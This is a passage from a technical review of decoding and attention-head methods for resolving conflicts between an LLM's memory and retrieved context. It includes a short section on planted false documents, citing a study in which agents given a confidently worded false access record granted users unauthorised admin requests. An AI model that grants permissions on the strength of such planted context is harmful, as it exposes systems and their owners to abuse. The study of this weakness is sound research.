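q_τ(t) ∝ p_prior(t)^(1−τ) × p_ctx(t)^τ

At τ = 0 the formula gives the prior, at τ = 1 it gives ordinary decoding with the context, and values in between mix the two. Above τ = 1 the exponent on the prior is negative, so the formula penalises tokens that are probable without the context. CAD with α = 0.5 and α = 1 corresponds to τ = 1.5 and τ = 2.

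The family has a simple geometry. For two tokens a and b, let d_prior be log(p_prior(a) / p_prior(b)), the lead of a over b without the context, and let d_ctx be the lead with it. The normalising constant cancels in the ratio, so the lead at any τ is

d(τ) = (1 − τ) × d_prior + τ × d_ctx

This is a straight line in τ. Unless the two leads are equal, it crosses zero exactly once, at

τ* = d_prior / (d_prior − d_ctx)

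and there the two tokens swap places. For London against Warsaw, d_prior = ln(0.05/0.80) = −2.77 and d_ctx = ln(0.40/0.50) = −0.22, so τ* = 2.77/2.55 ≈ 1.09, the same answer as before.

Let a be the right token and b its strongest rival. If d_ctx is positive, the right token already leads with the context in the prompt, and greedy decoding outputs it. If d_ctx is negative and lower than d_prior, the context has lowered the right token relative to b, and a higher τ lowers it further. A contrast beyond τ = 1 therefore helps only when the context has raised the right token relative to b but the token still loses, as London does. This is a precise form of premise 1, that the signal exists but something outweighs it.

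Jiang and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about which τ correction needs. In correction, the prior is wrong and the context is right, and their proof assumes that the right token leads once the context is in the prompt. The right token therefore takes the lead somewhere between τ = 0 and τ = 1, so greedy decoding, which corresponds to τ = 1, already chooses it. Yet when they design their own decoder, they write that correction needs τ above 1. That is true only for questions where the right token does not lead even with the context in the prompt, which breaks the proof's assumption.

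On NQ-Swap, Wang and colleagues found that greedy decoding followed the altered passage 48–57% of the time in four base models (models not further trained to follow instructions). CAD at α = 1 raised this to 78–81% in the three Llama models and to 67% in Mistral 7B. Llama 3 8B gained 30 points, so on many of these questions the passage had raised the replacement name's probability, but not enough for greedy decoding to choose it.

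Because the replacement names are false, that success also means giving wrong answers. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) show this on questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly on its own. When the context was false, CAD raised the share of wrong answers from 19.9% to 47.9%.

CAD helps newer instruction-tuned models less. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, compared CAD with ordinary decoding on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Ministral 3 8B, and exact match on NQ-Swap did not rise for any of them. With GPT-4o-mini as a more lenient judge, the gains were 1.8, 6.3 and 1.9 points. Their own decoder switches between the two runs from token to token and uses a contrast for only 1–2% of tokens. This low rate doesn't show how often a contrast would have helped, because the decoder can use one only when the top two tokens with the context are within 0.05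 of each other. On the invented Poland prompt the gap is 0.10, so the decoder would output Warsaw from either run.

### Damage where nothing needed fixing

If the context and the model's memory agree, CAD should in theory do nothing, because the runs with and without the context would give the same probabilities. Every ratio would then be 1, and α would have no effect. Wang and colleagues tested this by putting 500 questions to Llama 3 70B without a passage, then editing each question's passage to contain the model's own answer. Given these passages, the model produced the expected answer 88.2% of the time under greedy decoding and 64.0% under CAD. They also measured the rank correlation between the order of the 20 most probable tokens before and after CAD. It was 0.56 on conflicting passages and 0.57 on agreeing ones, so CAD reordered the tokens about as much when there was no conflict.

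Besides supplying an answer, a document changes the likely wording, the topic and the point at which the model stops, and CAD amplifies all of these changes together. The effect is strongest where the model's memory is confident and right. Suppose a passage about penicillin is in the prompt and the answer so far is "Alexander". Without the passage, the model gives "Fleming" a probability of 0.98 and a full stop 0.001. With the passage, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, perhaps because the passage uses the first name by itself somewhere. Greedy decoding still continues with "Fleming", which is 18 times as likely as the full stop. At α = 1, CAD gives "Fleming" a score of 0.90 × (0.90/0.98) ≈ 0.83 and the full stop a score of 0.05 × (0.05/0.001) = 2.5, so the answer ends at "Alexander". The swap comes at τ* ≈ 1.7, well within the usual range. Jiang and colleagues prove that when both sources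 give the right token the highest probability, any swap must lie above τ = 1, but CAD always operates above 1, so this result alone gives it no safety margin.

The same formula applies to stopping in general, where one token continues the answer and the other ends it. If the context raises the probability of continuing relative to stopping, a high τ makes answers run on. If the context lowers it, a high τ cuts answers short. Jiang and colleagues found that each of three base models failed in a different way on questions where both the passage and the model's memory were right.

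- Llama 3 8B ran on. The question which country has the most pyramids has the answer "Sudan", and at τ = 0.75 the model gave that one word. At τ = 2 it copied a whole sentence about Sudan's pyramids from the passage.
- Qwen 2.5 7B stopped too soon. "Greenland shark" became "Greenland", "Alexander Fleming" became "Alexander" and "Sargasso Sea" became "Sargasso".
- Mistral 7B produced junk, including long rows of underscores, scraps of website boilerplate and the bare word "Instructions:".

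Jiang and colleagues attribute Qwen's early stopping to the high probability that its prior gives to stop tokens. But in their formula, a high prior probability lowers a token's score when τ is above 1, which should make stopping less likely. The Fleming example seems to offer a better explanation. The runs with and without the context both include the answer so far, so after the first word of a familiar name, the prior gives the next word a probability near 1, and CAD penalises that word.

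Their account of Mistral fits the formula. Suppose that in the Poland prompt, a row of underscores has a probability of 0.002 with the false statement and 0.000001 without it. At α = 1 its score is 0.002 × 2,000 = 4.0, above London's 0.40 × 8 = 3.2, so the model outputs underscores. At α = 0.5 London scores higher, by 1.13 to 0.09. A plausibility threshold of β = 0.1 would exclude the underscores at any α, since the cut-off is a tenth of Warsaw's 0.50. It would also exclude the full stop after "Alexander", but it would do little to stop answers from running on, because continuing is often plausible.

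CAD can damage the content of an answer as well as its format. Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B how many steps the CN Tower has, with an article that gives 1,776 steps to the main deck and 2,576 to a higher platform. Greedy decoding answered 1,776, which is wrong according to the reference answer, while CAD described two people who had climbed the tower and gave no number of steps. In an example from Tao and Agrawal, the question is who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model already had the right answer, Michael Gambon, and the passage repeats it, but CAD answers "Richard Harris", the first actor. Tao and Agrawal call this neutral regression, where the model loses a correct answer although the context had nothing to correct.

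### Losses on standard questions

Together, these failures cause large losses on ordinary question sets with correct passages. The table shows the exact match scores that Jiang and colleagues measured on base models, first for greedy decoding and then for CAD at α = 1. HotpotQA questions require facts from two articles, and TabMWP consists of school math problems about tables.

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | TabMWP |
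|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31.6 → 14.8 | 54.4 → 18.6 | 18.6 → 5.4 | 29.5 → 12.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 → 15.8 | 56.5 → 23.9 | 19.5 → 4.6 | 7.9 → 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.4 → 21.9 | 39.2 → 7.0 | 29.0 → 3.7 | 37.5 → 13.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.5 → 30.4 | 59.0 → 38.1 | 23.8 → 10.6 | 21.1 → 14.8 |

Exact match scores a long answer that contains the right name the same as a wrong answer, so part of each drop comes from the format of the answers. F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, still fell from 47.7 to 30.7 for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions. The size of the drop also depends on the test set-up. When Wang and colleagues ran the same model on the same questions at the same α, exact match fell from 44.6% to 36.0%, about half the drop that Jiang and colleagues report.

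Answer format can also raise CAD's score. In the tests by Tao and Agrawal, CAD raised Llama 3.1 8B's exact match on HotpotQA from 43.4% to 53.6% when the prompt held only the relevant articles. When GPT-4o-mini graded the answers by meaning, the score fell from 86.4% to 80.0%. By these grades, CAD beat ordinary decoding on only one of ten question sets, NQ-Swap, in each of the three models.

### How much of the damage comes from α = 1

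Shi and colleagues reported that α = 0.5 worked well on all their datasets and that a higher value helped when the context conflicted with the model's memory. Later comparisons mostly used α = 1 for every set of questions, whether or not it contained such conflicts. Letting α vary would be a fairer test of the method.

Jiang and colleagues did so in an appendix, but only on their own benchmark, not on the standard sets in the table above. The rows below cover questions with a correct passage, and the second column shows whether the model could also answer from memory. The α = 0 column is greedy decoding.

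| Model | Memory | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | wrong | 59.5 | 44.5 | 33.0 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | right | 64.8 | 41.5 | 30.5 | 21.3 |
| Mistral 7B | wrong | 91.3 | 90.8 | 87.0 | 70.5 |
| Mistral 7B | right | 82.8 | 83.8 | 73.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 89.5 | 77.5 | 58.5 | 25.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 86.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 | 36.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | wrong | 86.5 | 85.3 | 80.3 | 66.0 |
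| Llama 2 13B | right | 93.8 | 92.0 | 85.5 | 72.5 |

At α = 0.25, a quarter of the usual strength, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B lose at most two points, so the fixed setting causes nearly all of the damage in those models. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B already lose 12 to 23 points at that strength. CAD gains in only one cell of the table, by one point. It doesn't help even in the rows with wrong memory, which should favour it, because greedy decoding already follows the passage in most cases.

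Llama 3 8B is an odd case. When Jiang and colleagues moved it back towards the prior, to τ = 0.75, its exact match rose from 59.5% to 70.5% on the questions it could not answer from memory. Giving the passage less weight is unlikely to have taught the model the answers. It more likely ended its answers more cleanly, suggesting that exact match partly measures how cleanly this model stops.

For standard questions, the best evidence on α comes from Wang and colleagues, who tuned it for Llama 3 8B on 500 validation questions from each of five datasets. The selected value was always 0.25 or 0.5.

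| Question set | Greedy | CAD, α = 1 | CAD, tuned α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 36.0 | 44.4 |
| TriviaQA | 85.7 | 40.2 | 79.6 |
| PopQA | 80.5 | 74.3 | 78.2 |
| HotpotQA | 51.4 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| TabMWP | 52.2 | 26.6 | 46.9 |

Tuning α shrinks the average loss from 19.6 points to 3.7, so α = 1 accounts for about four-fifths of the original loss. Tuned CAD still scores below greedy decoding on all five sets. Setting α = 0 turns the contrast off and gives greedy decoding, so a search that included zero would probably have selected it.

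Instruction tuning reduces the losses in some tests. In the four instruction-tuned models that Wang and colleagues tested, CAD at α = 1 changed the average score over six question sets, including NQ-Swap, by −2.0 to +3.7 points. But it still lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's score on TriviaQA from 64.0% to 52.3%, and in tests by Jiang and colleagues, CAD lowered the same model's score on their sample of TriviaQA from 37.0% to 8.9%.

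Lee and colleagues give the most balanced recent estimate. They ran six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, used a separate set of questions to choose one α for all six, and compared CAD with plain sampling. CAD gained 7.8 points on passages altered to contradict the facts and lost 2.1 on ordinary passages. On the ordinary passages, it turned 12.2% of plain sampling's correct answers into errors, as when a correct "111" became "two". The losses occurred on answers that appeared in the passage, and they grew with the probability that the model gave the same answer without the passage, as expected from the Fleming example.

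Their two averages imply a rough threshold for when CAD helps overall. If a fraction f of the passages contradicts the model's memory and ought to override it, CAD helps when 7.8 × f exceeds 2.1 × (1 − f), or when f is above about 21%. With the α = 1 results of Wang and colleagues for Llama 3 70B, a gain of 28.0 points on conflicting passages and a loss of 24.2 on agreeing ones, f would have to exceed 46%. A user who doesn't know f can't tell whether a fixed contrast will help. Adaptive variants of CAD, which set the strength separately for each token, are meant to remove the need to know f.

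## Deciding which source to strengthen, and by how much

CAD amplifies the context whether or not it is right. Premise 4 requires whoever applies such a method to know which source the model should follow, but a system that answers questions from retrieved documents rarely has this information for each document. Several later methods try to infer which source to strengthen, or by how much, from signals inside the model, mostly the two sets of probabilities that CAD already computes.

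Jiang and colleagues divide questions into three states. In correction, the model's memory is wrong and the context is right, so the context should get more weight. In resistance, memory is right and the context is wrong, so memory should get more weight. In agreement, both are right and it is best to change nothing. These states leave out the case in which both sources are wrong, which no weighting of the two is likely to fix. That case can be common. On the development set that Pham and Tran used, a Qwen model got 37.9% of questions wrong both from memory alone and from the document alone, and a Llama model got 45.8% wrong both ways, though another prompt might have brought out some of the missing knowledge.

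A method for the three states has to choose whether to move towards the context or back towards memory, and how far. In the family of distributions q_τ, greedy decoding corresponds to τ = 1. Values above 1 move towards the context, values below 1 move back towards memory, and the distance from 1 sets the strength.

### Setting the strength token by token

AdaCAD, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps CAD's formula but computes a new contrast strength for every token:

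α_t = JSD(p_prior, p_ctx)

AdaCAD sets α to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the context. DoLa uses the same measure to choose a layer. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the context changes nothing and 1 when the two distributions have no token in common. On the invented numbers for the Poland prompt, it is about 0.14. London overtakes Warsaw at α ≈ 0.09, so AdaCAD outputs London. In the invented Fleming example, the passage barely changes the probability of the next word, and the divergence is about 0.03. The full stop would need α ≈ 0.7 to become the most probable token, so AdaCAD completes the name that CAD cuts short.

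Wang and colleagues tested AdaCAD on four base models and six question sets. Its average exact match score was 14.21 points higher than that of CAD at α = 1 and 2.41 points higher than that of greedy decoding. Nearly all of the gain over greedy decoding came from NQ-Swap, the set with false passages, where AdaCAD gained 13 points. On the other five sets, of ordinary questions, it gained an average of 0.2 points. AdaCAD therefore avoids most of the accuracy loss that CAD causes. When the passages agreed with Llama 3 70B's memory, AdaCAD scored 86.4%, less than two points below greedy decoding.

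The weight still doesn't fall to zero when there is no conflict, probably because a passage also changes how the model words its answer. The highest α_t within an answer averaged 0.28 on agreeing passages and 0.45 on conflicting ones. In summaries, the weight starts too low because the first tokens are generic and the divergence is small, so Wang and colleagues set a minimum α of 0.3. With that minimum, Llama 3 70B scored 85.1 for factual consistency on TofuEval using AdaCAD, slightly above the 83.9 it scored using CAD.

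*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced COIECD, which decides for each token whether or not it signals a conflict with the model's knowledge. The idea is that text consistent with that knowledge has a predictable level of surprise, so a token far from that level signals a conflict.

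1. For each token t, COIECD computes −log p_ctx(t), the token's surprise with the context in the prompt, and subtracts the entropy of p_prior.
2. It passes these values through a softmax.
3. It labels a token as conflicting if its result is above a quarter of the largest one or below four times the smallest one. If only one token is below the lower limit, the method ignores that limit.
4. Conflicting tokens get the score log p_ctx + α × (log p_ctx − log p_prior), and all others get log p_prior + α × (log p_ctx − log p_prior).

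COIECD scores conflicting tokens with CAD. At α = 1, the setting in the main experiments, its score for non-conflicting tokens simplifies to log p_ctx, which is ordinary decoding.

As printed, though, COIECD's conflict test depends only on the run with the context. The entropy of the prior is the same for every token, and a softmax ignores a constant added to all its inputs. The result in the second step is therefore proportional to 1/p_ctx(t), and a token falls below the lower limit when its probability is more than a quarter of the top token's. In effect, COIECD contrasts whenever two or more tokens pass this threshold, whatever the cause. On the Poland prompt, London's 0.40 is more than a quarter of Warsaw's 0.50, so London wins by 10 to 1. If the false statement had raised London only to 0.10, the method would have kept Warsaw.

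COIECD's gains are small in stronger models. Yuan and colleagues split Natural Questions by whether the passage conflicted with the memory of Llama 2 13B. On conflicting passages, COIECD raised exact match from 38.5% to 39.9%, and CAD raised it to 40.5%. On the others, COIECD lowered it from 73.1% to 72.4%, and CAD lowered it to 67.5%. The weaker OPT 6.7B gained ten points on the whole set with COIECD and nine with CAD. With passages from an automatic retriever, on questions that the model could not answer from memory, COIECD scored 16.84% and greedy decoding 16.80%.

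CoCoA combines several signals. Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, measure the distance D between the two distributions with the Rényi divergence, which responds more to improbable tokens. They add the entropy gap ΔH, which is how much the context reduces the model's uncertainty, and the margin m between the two most probable tokens with the context. With their settings, and leaving out a negligible constant, the formulas are

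k = σ(D + ΔH)

w = σ(5 log m + log((1 − k) / k))

q(t) ∝ p_ctx(t)^w × p_prior(t)^(1−w)

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here k is the degree of conflict and w the weight of the context.

In the reported results, Llama 3 70B with CoCoA averaged 77.9% on the same six question sets, against 68.7% for AdaCAD and 66.5% for greedy decoding. On NQ-Swap, it reached 88.3%, up from 55.7% with greedy decoding. The printed formulas are hard to reconcile with the NQ-Swap gain. The weight w never exceeds 1, so CoCoA can only mix memory back in. The model's memory is unlikely to favour a random replacement name, so mixing it in should lower that score. The weight also falls as the conflict k rises, the reverse of what the accompanying text describes. On the Poland prompt, w is about 0.00001, so CoCoA would effectively ignore the context.

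Jiang and colleagues found a likely explanation in the released code, which fixes w at 0.5 and adds a separate contrast term. Together these give τ = 1.5, the same as CAD at α = 0.5. In their tests on Llama 2 13B, CoCoA and CAD at α = 0.5 have identical scores in all three states. The two methods differ widely on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so this can't be the full explanation, but the reported gains are weak evidence for the three signals.

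The same re-test covers all three methods. The table shows exact-match scores averaged over Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TabMWP, where the context is correct.

| Model | Greedy | AdaCAD | COIECD | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5 | 31.5 | 21.8 | 24.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.8 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 11.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.5 | 38.2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 37.6 | 37.9 | 33.5 | 32.9 |

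Only AdaCAD in Llama 2 13B beats greedy decoding, by 0.3 points.

### Detecting conflict from attention

A trained classifier can decide whether to intervene, in place of a fixed formula. In *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use the attention weights of every head to compute a ratio that measures how the head divides its attention between the context and the answer so far. A one-layer classifier uses these ratios to predict whether the context conflicts with the model's memory. If it predicts no conflict, the model uses greedy decoding. Otherwise, it uses contrastive decoding with a strength between 0.5 and 1 that depends on the average ratio.

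On ConflictKG, the paper's own benchmark built from Wikidata facts, the classifier was right 84.7% of the time. Classifiers that used the model's hidden states instead reached 73.2% and 76.5%. With GPT-4o as the judge, the full method had the highest average accuracy over six question sets in all four base models. Llama 2 7B averaged 71.4% with the full method, 64.1% with AdaCAD and 56.9% with greedy decoding. Mistral 7B averaged 66.1%, 62.8% and 59.2%, respectively. The full method took 0.96 seconds per question, about twice as long as AdaCAD. Inserting irrelevant text into 30% of the contexts lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points, compared with 1.1 points for greedy decoding.

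These are the best results for any of the strength-setting methods, and they hold on both conflicting and ordinary passages. One puzzling result is Llama 2 7B's rise from 78.1% to 87.3% on the conflict-free half of ConflictKG. Questions the classifier labels conflict-free go to greedy decoding and so can't improve, which means the whole gain must come from questions it mislabelled. If it mislabelled 15% of the conflict-free questions, the contrast must have turned a net 60% of those from wrong to right. That is possible if the classifier's mistakes fall mainly on questions greedy decoding gets wrong, but Zhou and colleagues do not report whether they do.

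The classifier also needs labelled training questions, and it helps less on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. The method scored 81.1% on ConflictKG when trained on that dataset, but 76.9% when trained on NQ-Swap, which is below the 77.5% scored by CAD, a method that needs no training. Zhou and colleagues did not test instruction-tuned models.

More fundamentally, the classifier predicts only whether the sources disagree, not which one is right. Neither route shifts weight back to the model's memory, so a higher score on the conflict tests means more false answers, as with CAD on NQ-Swap.

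### Choosing the direction by confidence

Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), from Jiang and colleagues, also tries to choose which source to strengthen. For each token, it compares the highest probability the model assigns with the context to the highest it assigns without the context. J is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

- If max p_ctx > max p_prior, then τ = 1 + J, which moves the output towards the context.
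- Otherwise τ = 1 − J, which moves it back towards memory.

On the Poland prompt, the top probability is 0.80 without the false statement and 0.50 with it, so ARR sets τ to about 0.86. The ratio of Warsaw's probability to London's rises from 1.25 under greedy decoding to 1.8 under ARR. AdaCAD uses the same divergence but outputs London.

The opposite error is just as easy to construct. In the World Cup example, the prompt correctly reports Spain's victory to a model that has learned that Argentina are the champions. If the probabilities are the same as in the Poland prompt, ARR outputs Argentina. The gate has no information about whether the prompt's statement is true, which is the difference between the two cases.

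Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench to measure how often the gate chooses well. It starts from 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms. Each fact has three differently worded questions, a correct passage and a false one that replaces the right name with another of the same type. In one false passage, John Adams is the first president of the United States.

Models differ in what they know, so the benchmark sorts the facts separately for each model. The model answers the three questions without a passage, once with greedy decoding and then several times with random sampling. Its memory counts as right only if all three greedy answers are correct and enough of the samples agree, and as wrong only if all three greedy answers are wrong and few samples are correct. Jiang and colleagues discarded all other facts as uncertain and drew 400 items per state for each model. Discarding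 those facts separates the states clearly, but it probably also makes the gate look better than it would in use, because it removes the questions on which the model's memory is uncertain.

They tested four model families. The table shows exact match on the base models, first for greedy decoding and then for ARR.

| Model | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.50 → 75.00 | 4.50 → 33.25 | 64.75 → 76.75 |
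| Mistral 7B | 91.25 → 88.00 | 5.25 → 22.50 | 82.75 → 82.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.50 → 85.75 | 1.00 → 15.75 | 86.00 → 88.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.50 → 84.25 | 1.75 → 17.00 | 93.75 → 93.75 |

In resistance, CAD, AdaCAD, COIECD and CoCoA all scored below 3.5% on every model. ARR scored 15.75–33.25%, and most of that gain comes from its choice of direction. When Jiang and colleagues kept ARR's gate but fixed the strength at 0.5 in Qwen 2.5 7B, the average over the three states was 59.9%, compared with 63.3% for full ARR and 54.8% for AdaCAD. The strength formula also helped on the four standard question sets, where full ARR scored 40.1% and the fixed-strength version 37.8%.

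Even so, ARR fails on two-thirds to five-sixths of resistance questions. The same models answered 72–94% of these questions correctly without the passage, so they still lose most of the right answers they had in memory.

### What ARR gives up

In Jiang and colleagues' table, ARR lowers correction by 2.25 to 3.75 points in three of the four base models, although they write that it improves resistance "without sacrificing correction or agreement". Llama 3 8B gains 15.5 points in correction, but a fixed τ of 0.75 alone gives it 11 of those points.

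The losses are larger on some standard questions. On Natural Questions, ARR cut Qwen 2.5 7B's exact match from 60.35% to 48.38%. F1 also fell, from 70.9 to 61.2, so the drop isn't only due to format. The same model gained 5.75 points on TriviaQA. Averaged over the four standard sets, Llama 3 8B gained 1.9 points with ARR, while the other models lost between 0.9 and 1.4. A likely cause of the losses is that a confident but wrong memory sometimes overrides a correct passage.

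Instruction tuning can make the trade-off much worse. In the chat version of Llama 2 13B, ARR gained 10.5 points in resistance but lost 17.8 in correction and 10.7 in agreement. Even without the loss in agreement, ARR would help this model overall only if the passage were false in more than about 63% of conflicts. The trade-off is much better in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, where ARR gained 23.75 points in resistance and lost 5.75 in correction.

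The benchmark's prompt makes resistance harder to interpret. When the prompt includes a passage, it also includes an instruction to answer "using only the references listed below". A model that follows this instruction gives the false name and scores zero, so greedy decoding's very low scores may partly reflect obedience. The instruction also provides a form of the knowledge that premise 4 requires, since the user has named the source that should win. It affects ARR only through the probabilities.

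### Confident documents that are wrong

The gate treats the more confident source as the more reliable one, which can fail when a false document is clear and emphatic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official-looking page gives London as Poland's capital several times, and the model assigns London 0.90 and Warsaw 0.05. The highest probability without the page is 0.80, so the gate selects the context. The divergence is about 0.64, which sets τ to 1.64. ARR then increases London's lead over Warsaw from 18 to 1 under greedy decoding to about 680 to 1.

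Experiments suggest that this is a realistic weakness, although they measured behaviour and not the gate itself. Someone who plants a false page can choose its tone and its claimed origin, and both affected models in these tests. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) gave AI agents a false record of a user's access rights. When the record stated flatly that the user was an administrator, the agents granted two-thirds of the requests in the test, on every model. When the same claim was hedged, they granted almost none. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models objected less to false statements attributed to a textbook than to the same kind of statement attributed to a friend.

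How certain a language model's text sounds is also a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. A retrieved page that a model wrote may therefore sound certain and be wrong.

The two probabilities that the gate compares are on different scales, even when nobody is trying to mislead the model. *ClashEval* (2024) tested an earlier rule that compares the average token probabilities of the answers given with and without the context. The probabilities without the context were spread almost evenly, while those with it were heavily skewed, so a raw comparison may favour one answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *ClashEval* suggests calibrating the two sets before comparing them, which ARR does not do.

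A model's confidence in a fact depends largely on how its training text presented it, so an outdated fact may be among those it holds most firmly. Models already favor firmly held facts without any gate. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a Llama model followed a conflicting context 84.6% of the time when its memory of the fact was weak and 53.8% when it was strong. A gate that favors strong memories adds to this tendency, which helps when the context contains a planted falsehood and hurts when the fact has changed since training.

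Better evidence about which source to strengthen has to come from something other than the two top probabilities, such as the document's date, its publisher or agreement among independent sources. Another option is to avoid choosing, as Pham and Tran's method does by giving the model's own knowledge a separate part of the answer, with its own statement of confidence. That part was right in 71–80% of cases when it contained a phrase such as "I am confident", and in 28–30% when it contained one such as "not sure". On questions where both sources fail, the method was right about as often as the best alternatives and wrong less than half as often.

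## Finding and reweighting memory heads and context heads

CAD amplifies everything that a document changes in the output. Head reweighting is more selective in principle, because it changes only the attention heads that carry one of the two answers. Pruning the heads that carry the context's answer gives memory more influence, and pruning the heads that carry the remembered answer does the reverse. Someone still has to choose which heads to prune, so premise 4 is as hard to satisfy as before. Head reweighting could improve on premise 2, a measurable separation between the sources, if researchers can find the right heads.

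### Crediting a head with an answer

The simplest way to find memory heads and context heads is direct logit attribution, which measures how much one head adds to the logit of each answer. For the Poland prompt, it has four steps.

1. Take the head's output at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to produce the answer.
2. Multiply it by the part of the layer's weights that belongs to this head, which gives the vector that the head adds to the residual stream.
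3. Multiply that vector by the row of the output matrix for "Warsaw", and separately by the row for "London". The results are the head's contributions to the two logits.
4. Subtract one from the other.

If a head adds 3.0 to Warsaw and 0.5 to London (invented numbers), the difference of 2.5 marks it as a memory head on this prompt. A context head has a negative difference. The calculation takes one run of the model, but it measures only what a head writes directly to the output. A head that works by passing information to later heads gets a score near zero, even if the answer depends on it.

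### One head in Pythia-1.4b

Yu and colleagues applied this method to the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b, using 200 of their country-and-capital prompts. The model had answered half of these with the city in the prompt and half with the memorized one. The heads' roles varied between batches of prompts, but a few heads consistently pushed towards one of the two answers. Yu and colleagues then multiplied the output of each of these heads by a range of scales and kept the head and scale that changed the most answers in the intended direction.

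The strongest result came from scaling head 7 in layer 15 (15.7) by s = −0.7. A negative scale reverses the sign of a head's contribution. In the first invented Poland example, suppose one head supplies 3 of the 7 that memory adds to Warsaw's logit. Pruning that head lowers the logit from 9 to 6. Scaling it by −0.7 makes it subtract 2.1, which lowers the logit to 3.9.

Across all 62,992 prompts, this change to one head raised the share of replies giving the prompt's city from 26% to 86.2% (the abstract gives 88%) and cut the share giving the remembered city from 43% to 4%. About 39 points of the 60-point gain therefore came from replies that had given the remembered city. The other 21 or so came from replies that had named neither city, many of which only repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda".

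The intervention also changed the wording of the replies. The number that began with "The capital of", the country's name and "is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those 57,440 replies gave the city in the prompt. Almost all the context answers therefore came from replies that copied the false sentence. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the opening words of an answer can decide which city follows, so part of the effect may come from the new opening and not from a weaker memory of Warsaw. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that scaling the head down makes the model attend more to the prompt and copy from it, but they did not test this.

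Getting the model to give the remembered answer more often was harder. Scaling head 15.7 up raised remembered answers only from 43% to 50%, and scaling the context head down did no better. Scaling the context head up raised the share of answers naming the prompt's city by 12 points and lowered the remembered city's share by about 20, so some answers changed from the remembered city to neither city. The paper labels this context head 19.14, 19.12 and 19.4 in different places, which makes the result hard to reproduce. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention may be the wrong place to strengthen memory, because other work locates stored facts in the feed-forward blocks.

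They also examined what head 15.7 can write. A singular value decomposition splits the head's weights into separate output directions, ranked by strength, and the output matrix shows which tokens each direction favours. Many directions favoured geographical tokens such as "Italy", "Naples", "Brazil" and "Nigeria". The context head's directions had no such theme. Another head, 11.11, gave similar results when scaled down, but its directions had no readable theme either. A head can therefore have a strong effect without readable weights.

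If head 15.7 mainly supplies place names, that would explain why the intervention failed to transfer to COUNTERFACT. Yu and colleagues kept only the COUNTERFACT questions that the model answered correctly when given no false statement, and reused the same heads and scales. The model gave both the remembered answer and the context's answer less often, and gave invalid answers more often. Yu and colleagues don't report exact percentages.

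### Path patching

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used a causal test to look for memory heads and context heads. They first traced how the answer reaches the last position of the prompt in GPT-2 XL by blocking that position's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. When the model was giving the remembered answer, blocking the false city in the later layers made that answer more probable, and blocking the country's name in the false statement made it less probable. In the Poland prompt, the last position would draw "London" from the word "London" and "Warsaw" from the word "Poland".

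When the prompt also contained a true statement, GPT-2 XL gave the remembered capital 97.6% of the time, but it now copied the capital from the text instead of extracting it from the country's name. An answer that agrees with memory can therefore come from the context, and pruning memory heads would probably not prevent such an answer.

Jin and colleagues scored individual heads with path patching, which replaces one head's output while keeping the other heads' outputs fixed. Testing whether a head carries the context's answer takes three runs.

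1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which a meaningless placeholder replaces "London", and save every head's output again.
3. Run the original prompt once more with every head frozen at its output from the first run, except the head under test, which gets its output from the second.

The head's score is the change in the gap between the two answers:

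S = [p(London) − p(Warsaw)] in the original run − [p(London) − p(Warsaw)] in the patched run

Suppose the original run gives London 0.60 and Warsaw 0.30, and the patched run gives London 0.35 and Warsaw 0.50. The score is 0.30 − (−0.15) = 0.45, so this head contributed strongly to London's lead over Warsaw. A negative score means the head was lowering London's probability relative to Warsaw's. For memory heads, the corrupted prompt keeps "London" and replaces both mentions of Poland, and the score uses Warsaw's probability minus London's.

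If the other heads weren't frozen, they would respond to the change, and the score would mix their effects with that of the tested head. Jin and colleagues compared path patching with a gradient-based score that takes less compute. It estimates how sensitive the answer is to each head from a single pass, but it mixes in the effects of other heads. When they pruned heads to make eight models follow the false context, the average share of context answers reached 88.8% with path patching and only 55.5% with the gradient score. In Pythia-12B, pruning with the gradient score lowered the share from 40.3% to 19.6%, although it was meant to raise it.

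### Pruning by PH3

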